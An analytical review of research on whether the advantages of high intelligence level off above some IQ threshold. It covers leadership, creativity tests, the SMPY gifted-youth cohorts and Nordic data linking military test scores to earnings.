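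The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* describes research that used four large data sets. In the largest, the College Board collected SAT scores and first-year grades for more than 150,000 students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006. In another, the US Army gave recruits an aptitude test and later evaluated the job performance of more than 5,000 of them. The other two linked high-school test results to college grades.

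In all four, people with higher scores did better throughout the range. Arneson and colleagues also found that the relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom, the opposite of what the "good enough" hypothesis predicts.

The first finding is more solid than the second because it concerns only order. Whether the relationship is "stronger" at the top depends on how the College Board spaces SAT scores and on whether going from a B to an A is as large a step as going from a C to a B.

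The college data also include many very able people. A random sample of 150,000 Americans would include about 3,400 people with IQs above 130 and 200 above 145, and college students are more able than average. The Army data include far fewer, since even a random sample of 5,000 would have only about 115 people above 130. The best objection to the college result is that first-year grades come largely from exams, which resemble the SAT, and an advantage on exams might not carry over to work. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a threshold in learning than in careers.

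### Leaders who may be too clever for their group

Simonton's theory predicts a peak, which is a more specific claim than a threshold. He assumed that people follow a leader who is more intelligent than they are, as long as they can understand her. He put the limit of understanding at about one standard deviation. People who are further below her find her ideas too complicated, and people above her can see what is wrong with them. Her influence is therefore the share of the group who are below her but can follow her, minus the share who are above her:

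influence = [F(z) − F(z − 1)] − [1 − F(z)]

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and F(z) is the share of the group below that level. If the group follows a normal curve, influence is greatest at

z = ½ + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

A leader of average ability scores −0.16 on this measure, one at the optimum scores 0.19, and one three standard deviations above the group scores only 0.02.

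The best IQ for a leader depends on the group. It is about 118 for a group that averages 100, and about 148 for a group that averages 130 if both groups' scores are equally spread out. A team of physicists might therefore benefit from a leader whose reasoning most other people couldn't follow.

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on middle managers, mostly from multinational companies. They had ratings for 379 managers, 171 of whom also took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. About eight people rated each manager, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and the manager's boss. The researchers assumed the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted a peak at 124.

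Ratings of managers' leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120. They rose steeply with intelligence among managers of average ability, then levelled off, and were falling by around 130. This curve appeared for eight of the ten styles of good leadership measured. Adding the square of intelligence explained about 3 percentage points more of the differences in ratings, a much larger effect than the average in the four surveys.

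The falling part of the curve depends on very few people. The managers' IQ scores were roughly normal, with an average of 111 and a standard deviation of about 12, which implies about 38 managers above 120 and ten above 130. The equation could also show a decline even if ratings only stopped improving at 120, because a curve with a squared term that rises and flattens must eventually fall.

The researchers checked for this kind of accident in several ways. The curve remained when they removed the most unusual manager, and their equation predicted the rating of a manager they had left out better than an equation without intelligence did. But to tell a peak from a plateau, they would have needed to compare their equation with one in which ratings rise and then stay level.

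A lower rating also doesn't mean that a manager made worse decisions. Antonakis and colleagues stress that their results concern how people see leaders, and they expect the peak to be higher for chief executives, whose work depends less on getting along with subordinates. They also cite Simonton's estimates of American presidents' intelligence, which correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of presidential performance. That correlation is hard to interpret, because someone who estimates a dead president's intelligence from his biography already knows how his presidency went. The study of managers is a reasonable first test of the theory and gives some evidence that very intelligent managers seem less impressive to the people around them, but it doesn't show that intelligence above 120 makes anyone a worse leader.

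### Creativity tests

Most research on the threshold hypothesis uses tests of divergent thinking, in which people come up with many answers to an open question. In the alternate uses task, for example, they have a few minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as an umbrella. Researchers count the answers to score fluency, and sometimes have judges rate how original they are.

For decades, researchers usually tested for a threshold by splitting people at an IQ of 120 and calculating the correlation between intelligence and creativity in each group. They took a lower correlation in the upper group as evidence of a threshold. But the upper group covers a narrower range of IQs, and that alone lowers the correlation. Suppose creativity rises with intelligence in a straight line, with an overall correlation of 0.30. The correlation is then 0.26 among people below 120 and 0.13 among people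 above it, even though there is no threshold.

In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) modeled the relationship in 297 adults as two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which they estimated from the data instead of choosing in advance. For the number of ideas, the breakpoint was at an IQ of about 85. For originality, it was at about 100 by a lenient standard and at 120 by a stricter one that required many original ideas. Above these points, more intelligence seemed to bring little further benefit.

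These results could support a threshold hypothesis, but finding three different thresholds in one sample makes it hard to say what the hypothesis predicts. The sample also contains little information about the top of the range, because a random group of 297 adults would include about 27 people with IQs above 120 and seven above 130.

Weiss and colleagues list nine earlier studies, including this one. Five found a threshold, at IQs ranging from 85 to 120, and four found none. Two of those four, with 1,328 and 1,070 students, deliberately included many gifted children. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, a study of Chinese children, describes another comparison, of 338 children with IQs of at least 130 and 220 with lower IQs. There, the threshold pattern appeared only in the relationship between one kind of verbal creativity and two parts of the intelligence test.

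Weiss and colleagues then reanalysed two more sets of data, from 456 Austrian pupils and young adults aged 13 to 20 and from 438 adults. The correlations between intelligence and divergent thinking were 0.19 and 0.27. They searched for breakpoints, checked whether creativity scores varied more at some levels of intelligence than at others, and examined whether the creativity tests related to one another differently among more intelligent people. They found no threshold with any of these methods and recommended abandoning the idea.

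According to the reanalysis, its samples were probably large enough to detect a threshold, but this is doubtful for a threshold at an IQ of 120. Only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second were far enough above average to be past it. If creativity stopped rising there, a test for a break at that point would detect it only about one time in ten in the first sample and one time in six in the second. The third method went no higher than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 122. The reanalysis gives good reasons to distrust the older findings of a threshold, but it is weak evidence that there is none.

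*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger study, using data from 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. Their average IQ was about 120 on a test of picture patterns. If scores were normally distributed with that average and the reported spread, about 2,100 students scored above 130 and 320 above 145, far more than in the other creativity studies.

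The researchers found no significant break at an IQ of 120. The best-fitting single breakpoint was at 102. Below it, people who scored ten IQ points higher thought of about one more use for an everyday object on average, and above it they thought of about 0.3 more. The benefit therefore shrank but did not stop. This is a finding of diminishing returns, and spacing the IQ scores differently could straighten the line relating IQ to the number of uses.

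Even the break at 102 is less certain than the sample size suggests. A test for any break was significant, but the bent line was only slightly better than a straight one by the measure the researchers used to choose between models. About one student in ten scored below 102, and students with average scores who join an enrichment programme may be unusual in other ways. The breakpoint also fell with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in the oldest students.

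One of the study's more complicated models, with four breakpoints, has an almost flat line above 135. The change at 135 narrowly missed significance, and the researchers rejected the model as too complex. If the line really is flat there, the intelligence test's ceiling may be responsible. The outcome is also narrow, because Chiang and colleagues counted how many uses students listed without rating how good they were.

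Researchers have also reported breakpoints of 128 in Russia and 100 in the United Arab Emirates. Chiang and colleagues discuss whether this is because cultures differ in how they value or express creativity, though they accept that the tests might be responsible. The difference could also be due to chance, since the margin of error for the Emirati figure runs from about 76 to 124. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* (2019) raises the same concern about creativity research that Sorjonen and Melin raised about Spearman's law. People who do badly on both the IQ and creativity tests because of illness or confusion can make it look as if there is a threshold.

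Some researchers have returned to Guilford's original idea that intelligence is necessary for creativity but doesn't guarantee it. They test it by plotting intelligence against creativity and looking for an empty corner where people with low intelligence and high creativity would be. An emptier corner is stronger evidence that creativity requires intelligence. Several such studies support Guilford, but Weiss and colleagues object that the method ignores sampling error and that a few unusual people can change the result. The corner can also be empty by chance. If the two traits were unrelated, only about one person in 1,900 would be at least two standard deviations below average in intelligence and at least two above in creativity, so most samples of 400 would have nobody there. Even a truly empty corner would show only that high creativity requires some minimum level of intelligence, not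 that more intelligence stops helping above that level.

Listing uses for an umbrella is also different from writing a novel or inventing a machine. Other traits may affect whether people turn ideas into finished work. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* argues that how much intelligence helps creative achievement depends on traits such as openness, which includes curiosity and interest in new ideas. Jauk and colleagues also asked their 297 adults about their actual creative achievements and found no threshold. Achievements kept rising with intelligence even at fairly high levels, and the thresholds in that study applied only to coming up with ideas during a test. However, the achievements were self-reported, and few of the adults can have had IQs above 130.

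## Achievement within the top 1 percent

General surveys include few people with IQs above 145, so researchers studying very high ability have to seek them out. The psychologist Julian Stanley began doing this in 1971 at Johns Hopkins University. His Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) grew to more than 5,000 people, and its researchers still follow them. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow of Vanderbilt University, who took over the study in the 1990s, believe it has refuted the idea of a threshold. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists several of their papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified".

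### A college entrance exam at age 12

According to Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006), SMPY found its members by offering the SAT to children of about 12 or 13 who had scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test. The SAT had enough hard questions to spread their scores about as widely as those of ordinary high-school students. Few had studied algebra, so they had to reason through questions that older students had practised in class.

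The three groups that supply most of the results had different entry requirements:

| Group | Years of testing | Minimum SAT score, maths or verbal | Approximate rarity | IQ of the same rarity | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 | 1972–1974 | 390 or 370 | 1 in 100 | 135 | 2,188 |
| Cohort 2 | 1976–1979 | 500 or 430 | 1 in 200 | 139 | 778 |
| Cohort 3 | 1980–1983 | 700 or 630 | 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 501 |

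Lubinski and Benbow often write that the top 1 percent contains more than a third of the whole range of ability, because IQs there run from 137 to beyond 200. That fraction is a share of IQ points, not of ability, and almost nobody could score near 200 on the modern scale. Their studies require only the weaker assumption that a child who scores 700 at age 12 is usually more able than one who scores 400.

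SMPY's members are not a random sample of very able children. Most of Cohort 1 lived in Maryland, and all the children chose to sit a long exam meant for much older students. Their families may have been unusually ambitious, which makes comparisons with the general population hard to interpret. Comparisons between higher and lower scorers within SMPY avoid much of this problem.

### From the bottom quarter to the top

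Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, compared the top quarter of scorers on the maths section, who had averaged 620, with the bottom quarter, who had averaged 455. The sample was 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the first two cohorts. By about age 33, the top quarter had earned significantly more doctorates in maths and science and more patents. More of them also had tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

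Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe a similar comparison of more than 2,300 members, this time divided by their maths and verbal scores added together. Doctorates and scientific publications were again more common in the top quarter. For patents and high incomes, the rates were:

| Outcome more than 25 years after the test | US population | Bottom quarter of SMPY | Top quarter of SMPY |
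|---|---|---|---|
| At least one patent | 1% | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Income in the national top 5 percent | 5% | 4.8% | 10.5% |

Each quarter contained about 580 people, and the gap in patents was 8.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain it. Part of the gap may reflect the mix of men and women in each quarter, because men in SMPY scored somewhat higher and were about eight times as likely to hold a patent. If the researchers formed the quarters without separating the sexes, this could account for about 2 of the 8 points. Wai and colleagues made their comparisons separately for men and women.

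The incomes are less impressive. People in the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent were no more likely than Americans in general to have an income in the national top 5 percent, although most were still in their thirties and had their best-paid years ahead.

The most striking result concerns university careers. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 people from all three cohorts. These are their average maths scores at age 12 or 13, by how far they later went in the physical sciences, engineering, computing or maths:

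| Later position | Average SAT maths score |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree only | 575 |
| PhD | 642 |
| Post leading to tenure, university outside the top 50 | 659 |
| Post leading to tenure, top-50 university | 697 |

Only 18 people reached the last row. The lowest score among them was 580, which was higher than the scores of over 60 percent of the participants. If maths ability made no difference within this group, the chance of all 18 coming from the top 40 percent would be less than one in ten million. But even among people who scored 580 or more, only about one in 50 got such a post.

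These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at an IQ of 120 or 130. Nearly everyone in SMPY scored above that level, so if the benefit stopped there, the higher scorers should have done no better than the lower ones. A threshold at 145 is harder to rule out, because the top quarter would do better than the bottom quarter even if the benefit stopped somewhere between them.

### One child in 10,000

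Cohort 3 provides a test further up the scale. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 380 members of the cohort at an average age of 33.6. About 52 percent had a doctorate, compared with 31 percent of Cohort 2 and 24 percent of Cohort 1 at the same age.

They also compared the 380 with 586 people who had been graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments. The two groups were about equally likely to have tenure-track posts at top-50 universities. More of the 380 earned at least $100,000 a year, but the former graduate students were more likely to hold a patent (27 percent against 15 percent). On several measures, then, people identified by one exam at age 12 did about as well as people the best departments had chosen at about 24.

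Two later studies looked at people at the same level of ability. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) compared 320 members of SMPY's top group with 259 people whom Duke University had found with the same cutoffs:

| Outcome by about age 40 | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
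| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one book | 3% | 2% |

Results from the Duke group confirm that such people achieve far more than average, though the exact rates are less certain than they look. SMPY's figure for doctorates fell from 52 percent at age 33 to 44 percent at age 38. People don't lose doctorates as they age, so the difference must come from who was counted and how the researchers learned about their careers. More than 80 percent of the people in the earlier study answered its survey, but the more successful ones may have been more likely to reply.

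*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1 percent of 1,650 people from the top 1 percent as a whole had tenure at a major research university. SMPY's 1-in-10,000 group had reached 7.5 percent by age 38, when its members were about a decade younger than those 1,650 people. The Duke group's figure was barely higher than 4.1 percent, at 4.3 percent, though its members had also had less time. The evidence for a benefit from ability above the ordinary top 1 percent is weaker for tenure than for doctorates.

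### Terman's missed laureates

People often cite Terman's study of 1,528 gifted Californians as evidence that a very high IQ doesn't matter for great achievement. His team tested and rejected two boys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later won Nobel Prizes in Physics. None of the children he accepted won a Nobel Prize.

Nobel Prizes are so rare that the story is weak evidence. Suppose Terman's cutoff separated the top 1 percent from everyone else, and children above it were 20 times as likely to win a prize. For every child above the cutoff there are 99 below it, so the children below would still win about five times as many prizes.

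Even a perfect test would probably have found no future laureates. Suppose one American child in a million goes on to win a science Nobel, which is the right order of magnitude for that generation, and every winner comes from the top 1 percent. Then one in 10,000 children in the top 1 percent would win, and a group of 1,528 drawn from them would include no winner about six times out of seven.

The two misses suggest that neither boy was far above the cutoff on Terman's test. Lubinski and Benbow blame the test, which was mostly verbal, and think both boys would have qualified on a maths test. That is plausible, since both became physicists, but nobody can check it now.

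The same caution applies to successes. One SMPY member, Terence Tao, won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and another won the leading American prize for economists under 40. Two prizes among a few thousand people are too few to show much about how achievement changes with ability.

### Whether general intelligence makes the difference

Although the SAT is not an IQ test, Lubinski and Benbow argue that its combined maths and verbal score is an excellent measure of general intelligence among students of above-average ability. But SMPY admitted children for a high score on either section, and many were much better at one than the other. In the 1-in-10,000 group, some children with extraordinary maths scores had verbal scores only around the cutoff for the top 1 percent. If the two abilities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6, such a child would have a combined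 IQ of about 151, whereas Lubinski and Benbow put nearly the whole group at 160 or more.

The balance between the two scores also affected what people achieved. In Park's data, patent holders had averaged 626 in maths and 471 in verbal reasoning, while people who published literary works or nonfiction books had averaged 561 and 567, which is almost the same total. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) concludes that the level of a person's ability predicts how much they achieve, and the pattern of their abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. Comparing patents by maths score may therefore overstate the benefit of general intelligence, because the comparison partly measures a talent for maths.

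An older study avoids this problem by using IQ. Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, describes how in 1928 Leta Hollingworth and Margaret Cobb compared two groups of children, with IQs around 145 and 165, from age 8 to 11. The higher-IQ group learned more in reading, arithmetic and science, and the gap might have been larger if the school tests had contained harder questions. However, these were old-style ratio IQs, and doing well in school is much more like doing well on an IQ test than like inventing something.

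Spatial ability, such as imagining how an object looks when it turns, matters too. Among 563 SMPY members, it helped predict whether those who later published or patented would do so in engineering, biology or the humanities, even after accounting for maths and verbal scores. In Finland, where most men take ability tests during military service, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) linked the results to patent records. About 7 percent of the top scorers on a visuospatial test became inventors, compared with under 1 percent of men below the median. These men didn't volunteer for a talent search, so the result does not depend on ambitious families signing up their children. But it covers only one ability, and comparing top scorers with the lower half cannot rule out a threshold near the top above which higher scores make no difference.

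### Help from schools

High scores can also bring opportunities that widen the gap. SMPY served gifted children as well as studying them. Its members could attend summer courses that covered a year of high-school material in three weeks, and many skipped grades or started college early. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted by a reader of the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, objects that the researchers did more than observe talented children, since 95 percent of the participants in one study of the 1-in-10,000 group had some such acceleration.

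Acceleration probably helped somewhat. Accelerated children and others of roughly equal ability had similar adult lives in many ways, but where the groups differed notably, the accelerated group was ahead. Wai, Lubinski and colleagues (2010) studied 1,467 members with maths scores of at least 500 and found that those who had more advanced science and maths education before college later achieved more in those fields. Children who already loved science may have sought out more of it, so the courses may not explain all of the difference.

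*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) studied 1,586 people and compared only those with the same highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the pattern remained after allowing for the quality of the university. This makes it unlikely that the whole difference arose because higher scorers got into better universities, although the highest scorers may still have had more help from teachers, mentors and summer courses.

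Opportunity clearly matters for doctorates. Lubinski and colleagues give the rates for three groups of Americans in the top 1 percent, which researchers began to study in different decades:

| Study | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Terman, 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The men's rate hardly changed in 50 years, while the women's rose sixfold. Women with the same level of ability had very different results depending on when they grew up.

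### What the rates show about diminishing returns

SMPY's researchers often describe achievements as multiples of the rate in the general population. These population rates are small, so the multiples depend heavily on which estimate is used. In 2006, Lubinski and colleagues wrote that the top group earned doctorates at 50 times the normal rate, which they took to be 1 percent. Vanderbilt University (2014) compares 44 percent with 2 percent, or 22 times, and Lubinski's 2025 article gives 20 times.

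A large multiple can also describe a modest change in a person's prospects. The top quarter of SMPY was 2.75 times as likely as the bottom quarter to hold a patent, but 87 percent of the top quarter held none, compared with 95 percent of the bottom quarter. An investor looking for inventors would care about the multiple, while a parent thinking about a child's future might care more about the percentages.

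The rising rates are good evidence that the benefits of ability continue above an IQ of 135, but they don't show whether returns diminish. Doctorates are a useful example. On the normal curve, the average member of the top 1 percent has an IQ of 140, and the average member of the top 1 in 10,000 has an IQ of 159. Taking the rates for Cohorts 1 and 3 as typical of these two levels gives:

| | From the average person to the top 1 percent | From the top 1 percent to the top 1 in 10,000 |
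|---|---|---|
| IQ points | 40 | 19 |
| Change in doctorate rate | 2% to 24% | 24% to 52% |
| Percentage points gained per IQ point | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| Growth in the rate per IQ point | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Returns increase when measured in percentage points but diminish when measured as proportional growth. The answer also depends on how the ability scale is spaced. If the top 1 in 10,000 averaged a score of 191 instead of 159, each point would add 0.55 percentage points in both columns. If they averaged more than 191, returns would diminish even in percentage points.

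## Cognitive ability among top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Most young men in Sweden, Finland and Norway took an intelligence test as part of compulsory military service, whereas the children in SMPY volunteered for a hard exam. Researchers can link the military test scores to government records of later earnings to study the top earners of a whole country.

In 2023 three sociologists reported that the best-paid Swedish men had scored no higher on average on cognitive tests than men who earned half as much. Economists studying Finland and Norway found that average scores keep rising to the top of the earnings ranking. Even if they had confirmed the Swedish result, it would not mean that earnings stop rising at high levels of intelligence.

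### Scores in nine steps

The Nordic militaries report test results as stanines, a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. Each step from 2 to 8 is half a standard deviation wide. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) lists the nominal share of test takers at each step, from lowest to highest, as 4, 7, 12, 17, 20, 17, 12, 7 and 4 percent.

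The top stanine, 9, covers the top 4 percent of a normal curve, which starts 1.75 standard deviations above the average, at an IQ of 126. A man at 127 and a man at 160 both get a 9. A little over half of the men in this stanine have IQs above 130, and about one in 30 is above 145. If all of them gained 30 IQ points, the average stanine of any group they belong to would stay the same, so average stanines can't show what happens above 130.

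Luck on the test also makes the scores less accurate. *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior* reports a reliability of 0.81 for an older version of the Swedish test, based on 107 men who took it twice. Men in the top stanine have an average IQ of 132 on the test, so by the earlier formula their true average is about 126. Wahlkrantz and Melin report that one of the three Norwegian subtests is imprecise at the upper end and may have a ceiling there.

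### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the test scores of 59,387 Swedish men at age 18 or 19 with their wages from age 35 to 45. The wages were the gross pay that employers reported to the tax authorities. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Intelligenz und Gehalt*, this pay included bonuses and was adjusted for inflation, and years of part-time work or no pay also counted.

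Average cognitive ability rose with wages through most of the range, but levelled off above about 60,000 euros a year at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), the top 1 percent earned twice as much as the next 2 to 3 percent. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige among professors, judges, doctors and accountants were unrelated to ability.

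Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this because they think family background and luck largely decide who gets the best jobs. Their argument draws on a model that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012, which Oikofuge explains in *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. Simulated people try repeatedly to succeed at something, and their chances depend on their skill and improve with each success. When earlier successes matter a lot, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Very skilled people would do well even without early luck, but they are rare, so moderately skilled people with a lucky start outnumber them at the top.

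Ordinary luck doesn't produce a plateau. Suppose ability and luck both follow bell curves and simply add up to determine a man's place in the earnings ranking. The average ability of men at a given place, in standard deviations, is then

average ability = r × z

where z is their place in the ranking, converted to a normal curve, and r is the correlation between ability and earnings. If r is 0.4, men at the 90th percentile of earnings average 0.5 and the top 1 percent average 1.1. An average of one standard deviation is therefore unremarkable for the top 1 percent. The surprise in the Swedish data is that men near the 90th percentile already average about as much as the men at the very top. For luck to explain that, extreme luck must be more common than a bell curve allows, as it is when early success brings more success.

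### Two questions about the same men

Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are on average. Whether high intelligence pays is a question about how much very able people earn on average, and its answer can be quite different.

Suppose half of the top earners got there by luck and average 0 in ability, while the other half got there by ability and average +2. Together they average +1, which is no higher than the Swedish plateau, but those with high ability still get its full return in earnings. The table shows this example with 10,000 hypothetical men and three kinds of job.

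| | Held by 9,800 ordinary men (average 0) | Held by 200 very able men (average +2) | Average ability in these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 top jobs at 200,000 euros | 50 | 50 | +1 |
| 100 good jobs at 100,000 euros | 50 | 50 | +1 |
| 9,800 other jobs at 40,000 euros | 9,700 | 100 | +0.02 |
| Average earnings | 41,000 euros | 95,000 euros | |

The very able men earn more than twice as much as the others on average, and they are 49 times as likely to get a top job (25 percent against 0.5 percent). The last column, read from the bottom up, still shows a plateau, because men who earn 200,000 euros are no more able than men who earn 100,000.

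Among men with one of the two better kinds of job, the very able are no more likely than the ordinary ones to have the better-paid kind. If the Swedish result is right, this plateau suggests that ability helps men reach the top tenth of earners but not rise within it. Linköping University's cautious conclusion that one cannot infer high intelligence from a high income is fair.

*The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) compared Swedish men's scores on the military's cognitive test with psychologists' ratings of traits such as emotional stability. Men with low earnings or no job tended to lack those traits rather than cognitive ability, but cognitive ability was the better predictor of earnings above the median. It therefore still matters among better-paid Swedes, though this comparison doesn't show whether its benefit grows or shrinks further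 up the scale.

### Finland and Norway

Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish data within weeks of its publication. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), he ranked men born between 1962 and 1974 by their average earnings from age 35 to 45 and calculated the average test score at each percentile. Below the top tenth of earners, his graph is much like the Swedish one, with average ability roughly flat up to about the 40th percentile and then rising. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper, while the Swedish one goes flat.

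The difference is especially clear in the share of men who got the highest stanine. In Finland this share rises to 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners, while in Sweden it is flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile and then falls steeply.

In Finland, 29 percent of men in the top 1 percent of earners scored in the top stanine, but only about 7 percent of men in the top stanine reach the top 1 percent of earners. This estimate assumes that the top stanine holds its nominal 4 percent of men. The true figure is somewhat lower, because rising scores had put more men in the top stanine. Ability rises steeply with earnings in Finland, but most top earners are still outside the top stanine.

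*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) extended the work to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Its summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, describes very similar results in both. The top 1 percent of earners score one standard deviation higher than median earners, who score about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 percent. Some men with high scores earn very little, but hardly any with the lowest scores are top earners. Guilford described a similar pattern for creativity.

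Because the graphs use percentiles, even a straight-line relationship between two normally distributed variables would get steeper at the top, so the steepness alone is not evidence of increasing returns. The table compares three of Terviö's averages with the averages a straight line would give if the correlation were a little above 0.4.

| Place in the earnings ranking | Average test percentile in Finland | Average test percentile with a straight line |
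|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 66 |
| Top 1 percent | 80 | 80 |

The two columns nearly match, so the Finnish results are about what one would expect if ability mattered as much at the top of the range as elsewhere.

Terviö also calculated average earnings at each percentile of ability, which tests more directly whether ability pays. Instead of stanines, he used a continuous score, an average of the three subtests weighted to best predict later earnings. The weights can change how people rank in ability, but they don't force earnings to rise in a straight line with it. From the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, average earnings rank rises in almost a straight line, then slightly more steeply. The steepening is more visible when earnings are measured in euros, partly because earnings are so unequal at the top.

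This analysis distinguishes somewhat higher scores than stanines can, because the top 1 percent on the test would start at an IQ of about 135. The steepening is again weak evidence about returns per IQ point, but earnings do rise over the last four percentiles, where they would be flat if the benefit stopped at an IQ of 126. Finnish inventors are also most common among the highest scorers.

The true rise in euros may be larger, because Statistics Finland replaces each year's top 1 percent of wages with the median of that group. A man who earned ten times that median is therefore recorded with the same wage as one who just exceeded it. This replacement affected 11 percent of the yearly wages of men who scored in the top 1 percent on the test. All men who scored above 135 are still in one group, so the data cannot be used to compare the earnings of men at 140 with those of men at 160.

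### Why Sweden might differ

Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. Chance can't explain it, because each percentile of the Swedish sample has about 594 men, so the margin of error for its average ability is around one IQ point. By comparison, a straight line with a correlation of 0.4 predicts a rise of about eight points between the 90th percentile and the top 1 percent. The width of the stanines can't explain it either, because Terviö got nearly the same curve with stanines as with his continuous scores.

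Some industries may pay more for reasons unrelated to talent. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) uses the same military scores to study Swedish finance. Between the mid-1980s and 2014, average pay in finance rose from 110 to 170 percent of the private-sector average. If banks had been competing harder for talented people, their employees should have become more able, but the researchers found no improvement between 1990 and 2014, even among the best paid. Relative pay rose in nearly all of the 30 most common occupations in finance, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Workers in information technology, law, consulting and accounting were more talented but earned less.

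A pay premium in finance lifts some men into the top 1 percent who would otherwise have ranked lower, which reduces the average ability there. Suppose a fifth of the top earners got there this way and average 0.5, while the rest average 1.1. The group's average then falls to 0.98. This drop is only about a fifth of the rise that a straight line predicts over the top tenth, so finance would need to account for a very large share of Swedish top earners to flatten the curve. Pay in finance has also surged in many other rich countries, so the premium could explain why Sweden differs from its neighbours only if it were much larger in Sweden or affected more of the top earners there.

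Wages may also be a poor measure of income at the top. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts Swedish men's income from interest, dividends and capital gains about three times as strongly as it predicts their labour earnings. A man who owns a company might pay himself a wage of 60,000 euros and take another 300,000 in dividends, and Keuschnigg and colleagues would count him as earning 60,000. If such owners are more able than employees with the same wage, they raise average ability at the wage where the plateau begins. However, Terviö points out that Finnish taxes also encourage entrepreneurs to turn earnings into capital income, and his results barely changed when he left out entrepreneurial income. The explanation therefore requires a difference between the countries in how people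 take their income or how officials classify it, and nobody has yet shown one.

Changes to the scoring are a less likely cause. In Finland, scores rose for years while the borders between stanines stayed fixed, until the average reached 5.87. In 1996 the military apparently moved the borders, and the average dropped to 5.17 from one year to the next. Terviö avoided the problem by using men who had taken the test earlier. Sweden introduced new versions of its test in 1980 and 1994, according to *Thinking positively*, a study of the genetics of high intelligence, so the Swedish stanines may not be comparable across versions. Other studies do treat them as comparable, including *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, which uses scores from 1969 to 1997.

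Even a scoring change as large as the Finnish one, which moved the average by 0.7 stanines (about 0.35 standard deviations), would have little effect on the plateau. If the share of men with stricter scoring were 20 percentage points higher in the top 1 percent than in the group below, the top group's average would fall by only 0.07 standard deviations relative to the lower group's.

Terviö also considers how hard the men tried on the test. Swedes took it before military service, whether or not they later served, while Finns took it in the first weeks of service. If many future top earners in Sweden didn't do their best, their scores would understate their ability, but nobody has evidence that they tried less than other men. The Finnish data exclude men who never served, but they include over 85 percent of the top tenth of earners. For the missing 15 percent to pull a group's average down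 from +1 to +0.5, they would have to average −2.3, which is hardly credible for high earners.

The most promising explanation is how the men in the Swedish sample were chosen. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) reproduces the description of how Keuschnigg and colleagues chose them. They started with 670,203 men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003, then kept only Swedish-born men with a test score from certain years and complete wage records for 11 years around age 40. This left about one man in eleven. Terviö's strictest sample kept about four in five of the Finnish men in his earnings data for the same birth years.

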